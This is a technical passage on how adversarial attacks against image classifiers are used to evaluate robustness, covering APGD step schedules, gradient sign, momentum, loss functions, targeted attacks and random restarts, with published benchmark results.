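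APGD also keeps a record of the point with the highest loss so far. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, it halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
2. APGD did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

The first condition detects steps that overshoot. The second detects a run that keeps passing the first test without improving its best loss, for instance because it is cycling. After halving the step size, APGD resumes from the best point found so far instead of the most recent one.

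The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each following interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. If $q_j$ is the length of the $j$-th interval as a share of the run, then $q_1 = 0.22$ and each later $q_j$ is the larger of $q_{j-1} - 0.03$ and 0.06. Croce and Hein round every checkpoint up to a whole iteration, so the $j$-th one is

$$w_j = \lceil N\,(q_1 + \cdots + q_j) \rceil.$$

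APGD checks its progress after 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of its $N$ iterations. With $N = 100$, the first check is at iteration 22, where APGD keeps its step size if at least 17 of the 22 steps increased the loss.

### What is left of the adaptation at ten iterations

With $N = 10$, the same formula gives checkpoints at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, because the last two fractions both round up to 10. Only the first five checks can change the size of a step, since the one at iteration 9 comes too late and the run ends before the one at 10.

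At this length, the 75% rule allows no failed steps. Three steps precede the first check, and 75% of three is 2.25, so APGD halves the step size unless all three increase the loss. The second check covers two steps, and both must increase the loss. From the third check on, each decision depends on a single comparison between two loss values.

APGD also uses a larger share of a short run for exploration. Counting the opening step, it takes at least four steps at 2ε in a 10-step run, compared with 23 in a 100-step run. If it then halves the step at every opportunity, the remaining six steps are ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and ε/16. With ε = 8/255, it can therefore take at most four steps of 4/255 or less. In a five-step run, it takes at least three steps at 2ε and none smaller than ε/2.

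Rounding also affects the schedule. In a ten-iteration run, code that rounded down would make its first check after two steps instead of three, and its next ones at 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Rounding up and rounding down give the same checkpoints at 100 iterations, so two implementations that match at that length could still differ at ten. It is therefore worth printing the checkpoints before reporting results from a short APGD run.

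### APGD against fixed steps

Croce and Hein ran APGD separately for budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations on four adversarially trained models, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images. They compared it with 1,000-iteration runs of PGD with momentum, each using one of seven fixed step sizes between 2ε and ε/100.

A run with a fixed step size also gives the results for every shorter budget, as long as the step size doesn't depend on the planned number of iterations. APGD needs a new run for each budget because its step-size schedule does depend on that number. An APGD run planned for 1,000 iterations doesn't reach its first checkpoint until iteration 220, so it is still taking 2ε steps at iteration 25, and stopping it there would make APGD look weaker than it is. PGD with a step size of $2.5\varepsilon/T$ also needs a new run for each budget, because a run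 planned for 1,000 iterations can move at most 0.06ε in its first 25.

APGD reached the highest loss at every budget. According to the paper's text, it also always gave the lowest robust accuracy, but the caption to the same curves is worded "almost always". With larger budgets, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first and finished higher. The fixed-step runs levelled off after a few iterations, except those with extremely small steps, which did not finish with better results either.

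Some of the fixed step sizes were too small for 25 iterations. Steps of ε/100 can cover at most ε/4 in that time, and steps of ε/25 can only just get from the centre to the edge. Others, such as ε/10 and ε/4, could easily reach the edge, so badly chosen competitors don't fully explain APGD's lead at 25 iterations. With that budget, APGD's first check still covers six steps and tolerates one failure. The comparison doesn't include smaller budgets, and it would be risky to assume the same lead at ten iterations, where the checks are much cruder.

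The test on 43 models used 100 iterations and five restarts. On each model, it compared APGD with the best of six PGD versions, which were the three step sizes with and without momentum. APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than all six on 32 models with cross-entropy, on 37 with the margin loss (the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score), and on 35 with a rescaled version of the margin loss. This comparison is demanding for APGD, because finding the best PGD version for each model requires running all six. APGD's average advantage over the PGD version that did best most often was 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the loss. APGD was also the best on four or five of six ℓ2 models.

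For most of the models on which APGD lost, the best fixed step was 2ε, as with the feature-scattering model above. If PGD finds clearly more errors with a step of 2ε than with ε/4, the model probably has misleading gradients, and a better step-size rule may not be enough to expose its weakness.

Adapting the step helps less on ordinary robust models. Antoniou and colleagues published results for 15 CIFAR-10 models, using a single 100-iteration run per image. APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 on all 15 models, by an average of 0.23 points with cross-entropy and 0.49 points with the rescaled margin loss. Part of these differences could come from the starting point, since PGD started from the original image and APGD from a random one. Antoniou and colleagues' own attack, which kept the fixed ε/4 step and used no momentum, beat APGD on all 15 models by switching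 from one loss to another during the run.

### Decaying schedules

Other attacks reduce the step size on a fixed schedule, regardless of the run's progress. Antoniou and colleagues describe two such schedules, one that divides the step size by ten at each of two set iterations and one that lowers it from 2ε to zero along a cosine curve. In their loss-switching attack with 100 iterations, the ten-fold cuts lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of 0.13 points across the 15 models compared with a fixed step of ε/4, and the cosine schedule lowered it by 0.15 points. Both schedules did better than the fixed step on every model, which suggests a small but real gain.

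A schedule tuned for 100 iterations may not work at ten. Compressing the cosine curve into ten iterations gives steps of about 2.0, 1.95, 1.81, 1.59, 1.31, 1.0, 0.69, 0.41, 0.19 and 0.05 times ε. Six of the ten are at least as large as the radius, and only the last two are smaller than ε/4. Over 100 iterations, the same curve has more than 20 steps smaller than ε/4, enough for a careful local search. Ten-fold cuts can instead make the steps too small. If a run starts at 2ε and makes its second cut with three steps to go, those three steps can move a pixel by only 0.06ε in total, so the attack uses six passes for almost no movement.

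Whether step sizes should grow or shrink over a run depends on the attack's goal. *PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) looked for the least visible change that fools an undefended ImageNet classifier. Its steps added up to exactly ε, and each run stopped soon after it succeeded. At 100 iterations, growing, constant and shrinking steps all fooled the model on every image, with average ℓ2 changes of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03 respectively. Small early steps reduce the change by letting the attack stop just after it crosses the decision boundary. This doesn't help an evaluator who counts every error within the radius equally and needs the attack to get as far as possible in a few steps.

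### Why attacks use the sign of the gradient

Once the step size is fixed, the attack still has to choose a direction. For a small change $d$, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(x + d) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i d_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient entry for pixel $i$. The sum has the same form as the linear score in the first section, with gradient entries in place of weights. The best ℓ∞ step of size $\alpha$ is therefore $\alpha \, \text{sign}(g)$, with a predicted gain of $\alpha \sum_i |g_i|$.

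For two pixels with gradient $(3, -0.5)$ and a step size of 1, the sign step is $(1, -1)$, with a predicted gain of $3 + 0.5 = 3.5$. Scaling the gradient itself so that its largest entry is 1 gives the step $(1, -0.17)$, with a predicted gain of 3.08. This step moves the second pixel by only a sixth of what the limit allows. Moving it the full amount would not increase the step's ℓ∞ norm, which is the larger of the two absolute changes.

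An ℓ2 constraint limits the combined change across pixels, so moving one pixel further leaves less room to move the other. The best step of length $\alpha$ is $\alpha g / \|g\|_2$, which moves the pixels with the largest gradient entries the most. For the same two pixels and a length of 1, this step is $(0.99, -0.16)$, with a predicted gain of 3.04. The sign direction scaled to the same length is $(0.71, -0.71)$, with a predicted gain of only 2.47. This is why PGD and APGD use the sign of the gradient for ℓ∞ attacks and the rescaled gradient for ℓ2 attacks.

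The difference grows with the number of pixels. If the 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image followed a normal distribution, a step along the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry equals $\alpha$, would gain only about a third as much as the sign step. A single unusually large entry would limit how far the step could change every other pixel.

Taking the sign also makes the step length independent of the gradient's size. In a two-class model, the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to $1 - p_y$. This factor was 0.378 in the linear example from the first section, but it is about 380 times smaller when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999. An attack that multiplied the raw gradient by a constant would barely change such an image. A sign step has the same length in both cases, unless the gradient is rounded to exactly zero.

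These results show only that the sign of the gradient gives the best single step on a linear loss. Over several steps on a curved loss, the attack might do better by using the magnitudes of the gradient entries or the gradients from earlier steps.

### Keeping the raw gradient

*Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) examines why PGD does worse with the raw gradient than with its sign, even though the raw gradient contains more information. The paper reports that a larger change in one step tends to bring a greater improvement in the next. In later iterations, sign-based PGD makes larger changes than PGD with the raw gradient and pushes more pixels close to the edge of the allowed range.

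Clipping is another cause, according to the paper. Suppose the radius is 8 and two pixels are both at an offset of 7.9. The raw update is 3 for one pixel and 0.2 for the other. Clipping sets both offsets to 8, so the altered image keeps no record that one update was 15 times as large. If the next update is −0.2 for both, they both move back to 7.8, even though the first pixel's two updates add up to 2.8. As more pixels reach the edge, the attack loses more of the information that was supposed to be the raw gradient's advantage.

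*Rethinking PGD Attack* proposes a different update based on the raw gradient and reports that it beats ordinary PGD in various settings without extra computation. If this holds in runs of five or ten steps, the update would be an attractive replacement. However, the paper's two explanations have opposite implications for short runs. After a few steps, fewer pixels have reached the edge of the allowed range, so clipping has destroyed less information, but an update that moves most pixels only slightly has fewer steps in which to move them far enough. Testing both updates on the model in question, with the same number of passes for each, would be safer than choosing on theoretical grounds.

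### Momentum

Momentum carries part of the earlier directions into the current step. According to Antoniou and colleagues, Dong and colleagues introduced it to iterated FGSM, in an attack usually called MI-FGSM. This attack keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients, each divided by the sum of its absolute entries, and steps along the sign of the total:

$$m^{t+1} = \mu\, m^t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(m^{t+1})\right).$$

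If a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign, the contributions cancel and the total reflects the longer trend. The weight $\mu$ determines how long past gradients affect the total. Suppose a pixel's gradient entries all have the same size, and the first three are positive. With $\mu = 1$, the gradient then has to be negative four times before the pixel starts moving down. With $\mu = 0.9$ it takes three times, and with $\mu = 0.5$ only once. A delay of three or four steps takes up much of a ten-step run but little of a 100-step run.

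APGD's momentum reuses a quarter of the last movement instead of adding up gradients. Croce and Hein also tested it in PGD with a fixed step, using 100 iterations and cross-entropy loss. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with a step of ε/4, robust accuracy was almost the same with momentum (44.81%) as without it (44.83%). With a step of 2ε, momentum reduced robust accuracy from 46.46% to 44.99%. Momentum seems to help there mainly by damping steps that are too large. On the feature-scattering model, where large jumps were an advantage, momentum raised robust accuracy from 57.31% to 61.15% with a step of 2ε.

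These figures give little reason to add momentum to a short attack with a step around ε/4. Croce and Hein's shortest budget was 25 iterations, and APGD used both momentum and an adaptive step, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of momentum.

### Conjugate gradients and Adam

The conjugate gradient method combines the current gradient with the previous search direction:

$$s^t = \nabla_x L(x^t) + \beta_t\, s^{t-1}.$$

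This resembles momentum, but the method recalculates the weight $\beta_t$ at every iteration, usually from how much the gradient has changed since the last one. On a smooth, bowl-shaped function, this prevents each step from undoing the progress of earlier ones. The loss of a neural network inside a box has no such simple shape, so only experiments can show whether the method helps an attack. Antoniou and colleagues write that Auto Conjugate Gradient, an attack by Yamamura and colleagues, outperformed APGD on many robust models. They don't give the number of iterations, and the result may not hold for ten, because a short run provides few gradient differences from which to calculate $\beta_t$.

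Adam, an optimiser widely used for training neural networks, keeps two running averages for each pixel, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first iteration, after Adam's correction for having seen only one gradient, this ratio is $g / |g|$, the sign of the gradient, so Adam's first step is a sign step. Later steps can differ in size between pixels. With the standard settings, a pixel whose gradient is +1 on both of the first two iterations moves by the full $\alpha$ each time, while one whose gradient goes from +1 to −1 moves back by only about $0.05\alpha$ on the second iteration.

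Adam stops pixels from bouncing between two values, which a fixed sign step cannot do. But if the first gradient pointed the wrong way for a pixel, Adam leaves that pixel almost where it was, and a five-step attack has little time to correct this. Antoniou and colleagues list Adam as an option and note that several attacks based on PGD have used it, but they don't compare it with the sign step.

Sign-based PGD, MI-FGSM and PGD with Adam all take the same first step if they start at the same point with the same step size. So does a conjugate-gradient attack that takes the sign of its search direction, because it has no earlier direction to add at that point. In a five-step ℓ∞ run, these methods can therefore differ only in the last four steps.

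## The loss the attack maximises and the class it aims at

Unlike changing the update rule, changing the loss can alter an attack's direction from the first step, because it changes the gradient. Most attacks on image classifiers maximise one of three losses or a combination of them.

### Three losses on one set of scores

In terms of the scores $z_1, \ldots, z_K$, with $y$ the correct class, the three losses are cross-entropy, the margin loss and the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

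$$L_{\text{CE}} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Many papers call the margin loss the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. The margin loss is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. Croce and Hein introduced DLR, which divides the margin by $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$ and stays between −1 and 0 while the model classifies the input correctly.

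Suppose a model gives four classes the scores 5, 3, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct. The softmax probabilities are 0.839, 0.114, 0.042 and 0.006. Multiplying all four scores by the same positive number never changes the prediction, but it does change two of the losses:

| Scores | $1 - p_y$ | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.684 | 1.153 | −0.2 | −0.67 |
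| 5, 3, 2, 0 | 0.161 | 0.176 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 50, 30, 20, 0 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | −20 | −0.67 |
| 500, 300, 200, 0 | $10^{-87}$ | $10^{-87}$ | −200 | −0.67 |

Rescaling multiplies the margin loss's gradient by a constant, which leaves its signs alone, so an ℓ∞ attack takes the same step. For cross-entropy, rescaling also changes the direction. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

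A step along the cross-entropy gradient lowers the correct class's score and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. If the correct class scores 5 and the wrong classes score 3, 2 and 0, the class scoring 3 gets 71% of the weight among the wrong classes. It would get over 99.99% if all the scores were ten times larger, and 38% if they were ten times smaller. The margin loss puts all of that weight on the highest-scoring wrong class at every scale.

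In a model with two classes, the cross-entropy and margin gradients always point in the same direction, so the choice between them matters only with three or more. DLR is defined only for at least three classes.

Because of the division in DLR, an attack can increase the DLR loss while moving further from an error. If the scores move from (5, 3, 2, 0) to (5.5, 3, 0, 0), DLR rises from −0.67 to −0.45, although the correct class's lead grows from 2 to 2.5.

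### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

As $p_y$ approaches 1, every weight in the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero, and a sign step fails once rounding makes the gradient exactly zero. With scores of 500, 300, 200 and 0, the largest weight is about $10^{-87}$. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which rounds numbers this small to zero, so the attack doesn't move. Smaller score gaps can also remove part of the gradient. With scores of 50, 30, 20 and 0, single precision rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1. Programs compute the correct score's weight as $1 - p_y$, which is then zero, so the gradient no longer directs the attack to lower that score.

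Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, each time running 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images at a radius of 0.031. With the original logits, nearly all the gradient entries were zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate measurement, even though it doesn't change the model's predictions.

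Their tests on the full test set show how large the error was. The model classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. With cross-entropy, all six PGD versions and APGD left accuracy at 78.94%, so changing the step size or adding momentum made no difference. PGD with the margin loss and a step of ε/4 reduced accuracy to 40.28%. Counting the zeros in the first gradient, which takes two passes per image, would have revealed the problem.

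### How much the loss matters

The table gives the average robust accuracy for each loss in the 43-model comparison from the previous section. The fixed-step column is for PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, the version that most often did best.

| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

In this test, changing the loss strengthened the attack more than changing the step rule did. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while replacing the fixed step with APGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

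However, most of that gain comes from three models with useless cross-entropy gradients. On these models, switching fixed-step PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 85, 39 and 20 points, which together make up about three quarters of the total gain. The average gain on the other 40 models is 1.1 points. The median gain is 0.36 points, not much more than the median gain of 0.25 from switching to APGD and keeping cross-entropy. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on 17 of the 43 models. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) similarly found the two losses about equally good on most models and the margin loss slightly better on some.

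The 15 CIFAR-10 models that Antoniou and colleagues tested are better evidence for the choice of loss, because cross-entropy did not collapse on any of them. With one 100-iteration run per image, the margin loss beat cross-entropy on 13 of the 15, and its average advantage was 1.5 points. With cross-entropy as the loss, switching from a fixed step to APGD gained only 0.23 points on the same models. DLR was weaker than the margin loss on all 15, by an average of 0.45 points.

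Both comparisons used 100 iterations on models from 2021 or earlier. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared the losses at 20 iterations. The margin loss still beat cross-entropy, raising the attack's success rate by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100, 2.4 on Tiny-ImageNet and 3.2 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. None of these tests used as few as ten iterations.

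### Where each loss fails

No loss is reliable on every model. The table shows robust accuracy on five CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's comparison, again under PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% |
| Defence that replaces the softmax cross-entropy training loss | 85.72% | 0.53% | 0.58% |
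| Atzmon and colleagues' defence | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.06% | 65.76% | 48.62% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity (radius 0.02) | 5.44% | 5.57% | 12.38% |

Cross-entropy did best on Mądry and colleagues' network, but on the next model it missed nearly every error that the margin loss found. On the bilateral model, the margin loss left accuracy 17 points higher than DLR did, but DLR did worst on the diverse ensemble.

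Croce and Hein consider DLR more stable than the margin loss. On the models they tested, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than five points better. But this comparison covers all six PGD versions and APGD, and an evaluator with a small budget can run only one of these attacks. With a step of ε/4, DLR was ten points worse than the margin loss on Atzmon and colleagues' defence, and a step of 2ε would have closed about half of that gap.

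Cross-entropy has an advantage against randomised defences. An altered image that barely crosses the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next run, and cross-entropy keeps lowering the correct class's probability after the image has crossed. On the randomised model that ended at 9.92% accuracy in the second section, APGD left 11.69% with cross-entropy and 15.88% with DLR.

### Aiming at each wrong class in turn

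The margin loss follows whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, which may not be a class the attack can reach. Antoniou and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has two inputs and three classes:

$$z_1 = 0.3x_1 - 0.3x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - 0.01x_2, \quad z_3 = -0.25x_1 + 0.75x_2.$$

At $x = (-0.45, -0.8)$ the scores are 0.105, −0.442 and −0.488, and class 1 is correct. The original ℓ2 radius is 0.4, but with these weights the nearest misclassified point is 0.50 away, so this calculation uses 0.6.

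PGD with the margin loss targets class 2, the higher-scoring of the two wrong classes. Moving the full 0.6 in the best direction cuts class 1's lead over class 2 from 0.547 to 0.092, and the attack stays there because class 2 is still the closest rival. Class 3 starts slightly further behind, but its score responds more strongly to the input, and moving 0.6 towards it puts it 0.119 ahead of class 1. Cross-entropy, which gives both wrong classes some weight, finds an error on its second step of size 2ε.

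A targeted loss fixes the wrong class $t$ in advance and maximises $z_t - z_y$. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack uses a different wrong class for each restart. If the scores are linear within the allowed set and the set is convex, as ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls are, each of these differences has a single peak that gradient steps can find. One restart for each wrong class is then guaranteed to find the worst change. The margin loss is the maximum of these linear differences, so it can have more than one peak.

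Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes to see how often this matters. With two restarts, an attack using the margin loss found 96.16% of the possible errors. When only one wrong class was reachable, it found 92.39%, while MultiTargeted found them all.

They also compared the two approaches on adversarially trained networks at equal compute. On three of four CIFAR-10 models, targeting just the two highest-scoring wrong classes did significantly better than ordinary PGD. The exception was Mądry and colleagues' network, where accuracy was 44.05% after targeting all nine wrong classes and 44.51% after PGD, both with 180,000 iterations per image.

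On ImageNet, the choice of loss changed how two networks compared. Under ordinary PGD, a network with added "denoising" blocks looked more robust than the same network without them, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equal.

Targeting works less well when the scores are far from linear. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21% and MultiTargeted to 88.43% after the same number of iterations. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the model's irregular surface, where trying new starting points helps more than trying new targets.

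DLR needs a different denominator when the attack targets one class. With scores of 5, 3, 2 and 0 and the third class as the target, the ordinary formula gives $-(5-2)/(5-2) = -1$. The loss stays at −1 while that class remains third, so the gradient is zero. Targeted DLR therefore replaces $z_{\pi_3}$ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores, which gives −0.75 here and lets the loss change.

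Croce and Hein found that APGD with this loss and nine targets beat five restarts of untargeted APGD-DLR on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models. The targeted attack used 900 iterations per image and the untargeted attack used 500, so the extra compute may explain some of the difference.

### Trying the likeliest classes first

Attacking every wrong class takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. The Minimum-Margin attack by Gao and colleagues ranks the wrong classes by their probability on the original image and attacks them in that order with the loss $z_t - z_y$, stopping as soon as one target succeeds. The MM3 version tries at most three classes, with 20 iterations each and APGD's step rule, so an image that survives all three takes 60 iterations, or about 120 passes.

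On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to three targets kept 99.1% of the success rate it had with all nine and took about a third of the time. On CIFAR-100, it kept 99.5% and took 3% of the time.

The table shows the attack's results on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The pass counts are for an image that survives the attack and exclude final checks.

| Attack | Passes | Robust accuracy |
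|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, cross-entropy | 40 | 51.14% |
| PGD-20, margin loss | 40 | 49.95% |
| MM3 | 120 | 46.69% |
| Minimum-Margin, 9 targets, 100 iterations each | 1,800 | 46.12% |
| AutoAttack | 9,727 | 46.12% |

MM3 came within 0.6 points of AutoAttack with about 1% as many passes. It beat margin-loss PGD-20 by 3.3 points, but it also used three times as many passes and a different step rule, so the targets may not explain the whole difference.

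### Targets with ten or twenty iterations in total

MM3 uses 60 iterations, which is more than some evaluators can run, and Gowal and colleagues used 200 iterations per run and 20 restarts per class in their equal-compute comparisons. Neither study therefore shows whether splitting a run of ten or twenty iterations between targets is worthwhile.

How far each run can move helps determine how many classes to target. With 20 iterations, an evaluator could attack the two most likely classes for ten iterations each, or three classes for six or seven each. With ten iterations, two targets get five steps each, which leaves little room to change direction at a step size of ε/4.

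Targeting all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 would leave one step for each. Real networks are too nonlinear for single steps to be reliable, as the gap between FGSM and PGD-20 on Mądry and colleagues' network showed. If the scores were exactly linear, a single step of size ε would be enough for each class.

Targeting only the most likely class is also risky. In the three-class example above, an attack that did this would have targeted class 2 and failed. Gao and colleagues tried ranking the classes on adversarial examples instead of the original image, but this brought only limited improvements.

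### Changing the loss during a run

Another way to avoid depending on one loss is to switch partway through. Antoniou and colleagues divide the run into equal stages, each with its own loss, and start every stage from the point where the previous one ended. They compare this with two earlier attacks:

- GAMA-PGD, by Sriramanan and colleagues, adds a term to the margin loss that rewards moving the model's outputs away from those on the original image. The term starts with 50 times the weight of the margin loss and fades to zero over the first quarter of the run.
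- The Margin Decomposition attack, by Ma and colleagues, maximises only one of the margin loss's two terms for the first half of the run and then the full loss. The next restart begins with the other term. This is meant to help when one term's gradient is so large that it drowns out the other's.

The averages below come from the published results for the 15 CIFAR-10 models, with 100 iterations per image in total. The last three attacks use decaying steps, and the others use a fixed step of ε/4.

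| Attack | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 58.47% |
| DLR alone | 57.40% |
| Margin loss alone | 56.95% |
| Separate 50-iteration runs on cross-entropy and margin | 56.08% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin | 55.80% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin, then DLR | 55.76% |
| GAMA-PGD | 55.76% |
| Margin Decomposition | 55.73% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin, then DLR, with Margin Decomposition's steps | 55.61% |

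Most of the gain from switching losses comes from using two different losses. Two separate 50-iteration runs, one with each loss, achieved about three quarters of switching's improvement over the margin loss alone. Starting the second stage from the first stage's end point accounts for the rest. A weighted sum of the two losses did worse than switching on every model, with both weightings tested.

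Starting with cross-entropy and finishing with the margin loss beat the reverse order on all 15 models, by an average of 0.4 points. Switching from the margin loss to DLR gained almost nothing, probably because the two losses are so similar.

GAMA-PGD, Margin Decomposition and the three-stage attack are nearly tied. With matching step schedules, the three-stage attack beat GAMA-PGD by 0.13 points on average, and more than half of that lead came from a single model. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that the earlier attacks may have succeeded because switching losses helps in itself. Every stage of their own attack uses a loss with several score terms, which should suffer from the imbalance that Margin Decomposition was designed to avoid, yet the attack did slightly better.

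These results may not carry over to ten iterations. Each of two stages would then have five steps, and with a step size of ε/4 the second stage could move a pixel by at most 1.25ε. If the first stage pushed a pixel to the wrong edge, the second could not move it to the opposite edge, though it could with 20 iterations. A third stage would leave three or four steps for each loss, and Antoniou and colleagues suspect that short stages are why a third loss sometimes hurt even at 100 iterations. GAMA-PGD's extra term would fade within two or three steps.

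### Margins between probabilities

A probability-margin attack maximises $p_t - p_y$, the probability of a wrong class minus that of the correct class. Like the score margin, this loss is positive once the wrong class is ahead. It therefore avoids the problem from the first section, where cross-entropy was higher for a correctly classified point than for a misclassified one. In that example, the probability margin is −0.10 for the correctly classified point and 0.10 for the misclassified one. But when the model is very confident, the gradient of this loss vanishes for the same reason as the cross-entropy gradient.

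Gao and colleagues tested a targeted version of this loss with 20-step PGD on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, alongside other ways of rescaling the scores. The plain score difference $z_t - z_y$ succeeded on 5,219 images, the probability margin on 5,172 and targeted DLR on 5,078. The probability margin succeeded on only four images that the plain difference missed. Running both would therefore have doubled the compute and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points.

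## Starting points, stopping rules and cheaper steps

After choosing a step rule and a loss, an attacker still has to decide how to divide the iteration budget. A budget of 100 iterations can go into one run or several shorter ones. An evaluator can also move iterations from images that are already misclassified, or probably never will be, to other images.

### What a new start can find

PGD from the original image follows the same path every time, so running it again finds nothing new. A random start changes the path. In the three-class example from the previous section, PGD with the margin loss moved towards class 2 and failed, although the radius contained points classified as class 3. Class 3 is the closer rival at 47% of the points within the radius, and a run that starts at any of them moves towards class 3 and succeeds. The probability of finding the error is therefore 0.47 with one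 random start, 0.72 with two and 0.96 with five.

If a run from a random start breaks an image with probability $q$, then at least one of $r$ independent runs breaks it with probability $1 - (1-q)^r$. Restarts mainly help with images that some runs break and others don't, since they do nothing when $q = 0$ and little when $q$ is close to 1.

With only two inputs, random starts can land in very different places, but with thousands they differ in every pixel and hardly at all in the model's scores, because the random changes mostly cancel. In the first section's linear calculation, a sign step of 8/255 on 3,072 inputs shifted the score by 0.96. If all the weights have the same absolute size, a uniformly random start in the same box typically shifts the score $\sqrt{3 \times 3072} = 96$ times less, or by 0.01.

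### One long run or several short ones

Attacks on some models need many steps per run, even when they use many starts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 ordinary pretrained image encoders within an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. They used five starts with each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, so every image got ten runs. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, 60.1% of correctly classified images survived when each run had ten steps, but only 8.4% survived when each run had 200.

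Ten steps of ε/4 cover 2.5ε, so too little reach can't explain this. The attack's gain over a single step closely tracked its gain from moving sideways from the first gradient's direction, and changing direction takes multiple steps. The longer runs helped less on another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, where they lowered survival by only 2.0 points.

The longer runs took 41.03 GPU-hours for the whole pool and the shorter ones 2.15, so the comparison did not use equal compute. An evaluator with 2,000 iterations per image could also make 200 ten-step runs, which would show how much of ViT-B/16's sharp drop in accuracy depends on run length.

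On adversarially trained models, extra steps usually reduce accuracy much less. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 57.4% under a shorter attack and 57.2% under a single 100-step run. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts and measured 52.9%.

Part of this large apparent gain from restarts may have come from a sample of unusually hard images, because the evaluator used only 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, later got 54.76% for the same defence on the full test set, with an attack that needed far less computation.

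In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences with 20-step PGD, first from one random start and then from 20. Compared with one start, 20 starts took 20 times the compute but lowered accuracy by only a further 0.4 to 0.8 points on five of the defences and 3.2 points on the sixth.

Doldo and colleagues come closest to comparing long runs with restarts under the same iteration budget. They attacked seven CIFAR models with up to 500 iterations per image, either in one run or with a new random start whenever the current run began to repeat itself. On four of the models, unsuccessful runs began repeating after 35 to 44 iterations on average, so 500 iterations allowed roughly 11 to 14 starts. Restarting lowered robust accuracy on these four by 0.25 to 0.34 points. On the other three, where runs went on much longer, it lowered accuracy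 by at most 0.10 points.

So even replacing hundreds of useless iterations with new starts gained at most about a third of a point. Restarting is less worthwhile at 20 iterations, because few runs have begun to repeat and each new start takes steps from a run that may still be making progress. Runs of five steps at ε/4 are also too short to cross the allowed range. With a budget of only five or ten iterations, one run is the safer default.

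An attack can also get some variety without restarting. *WITCHcraft* (2019) randomises PGD's step size for this purpose. Its advantage over plain PGD on CIFAR-10 widened as the number of steps grew, so it is less promising for very short runs. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) attributes a similar effect to conjugate-gradient directions. APGD's large opening steps have the same purpose, and Croce and Hein cite the success of random restarts as a reason to spend so much of the run on this exploratory phase.

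### Starts that change the scores

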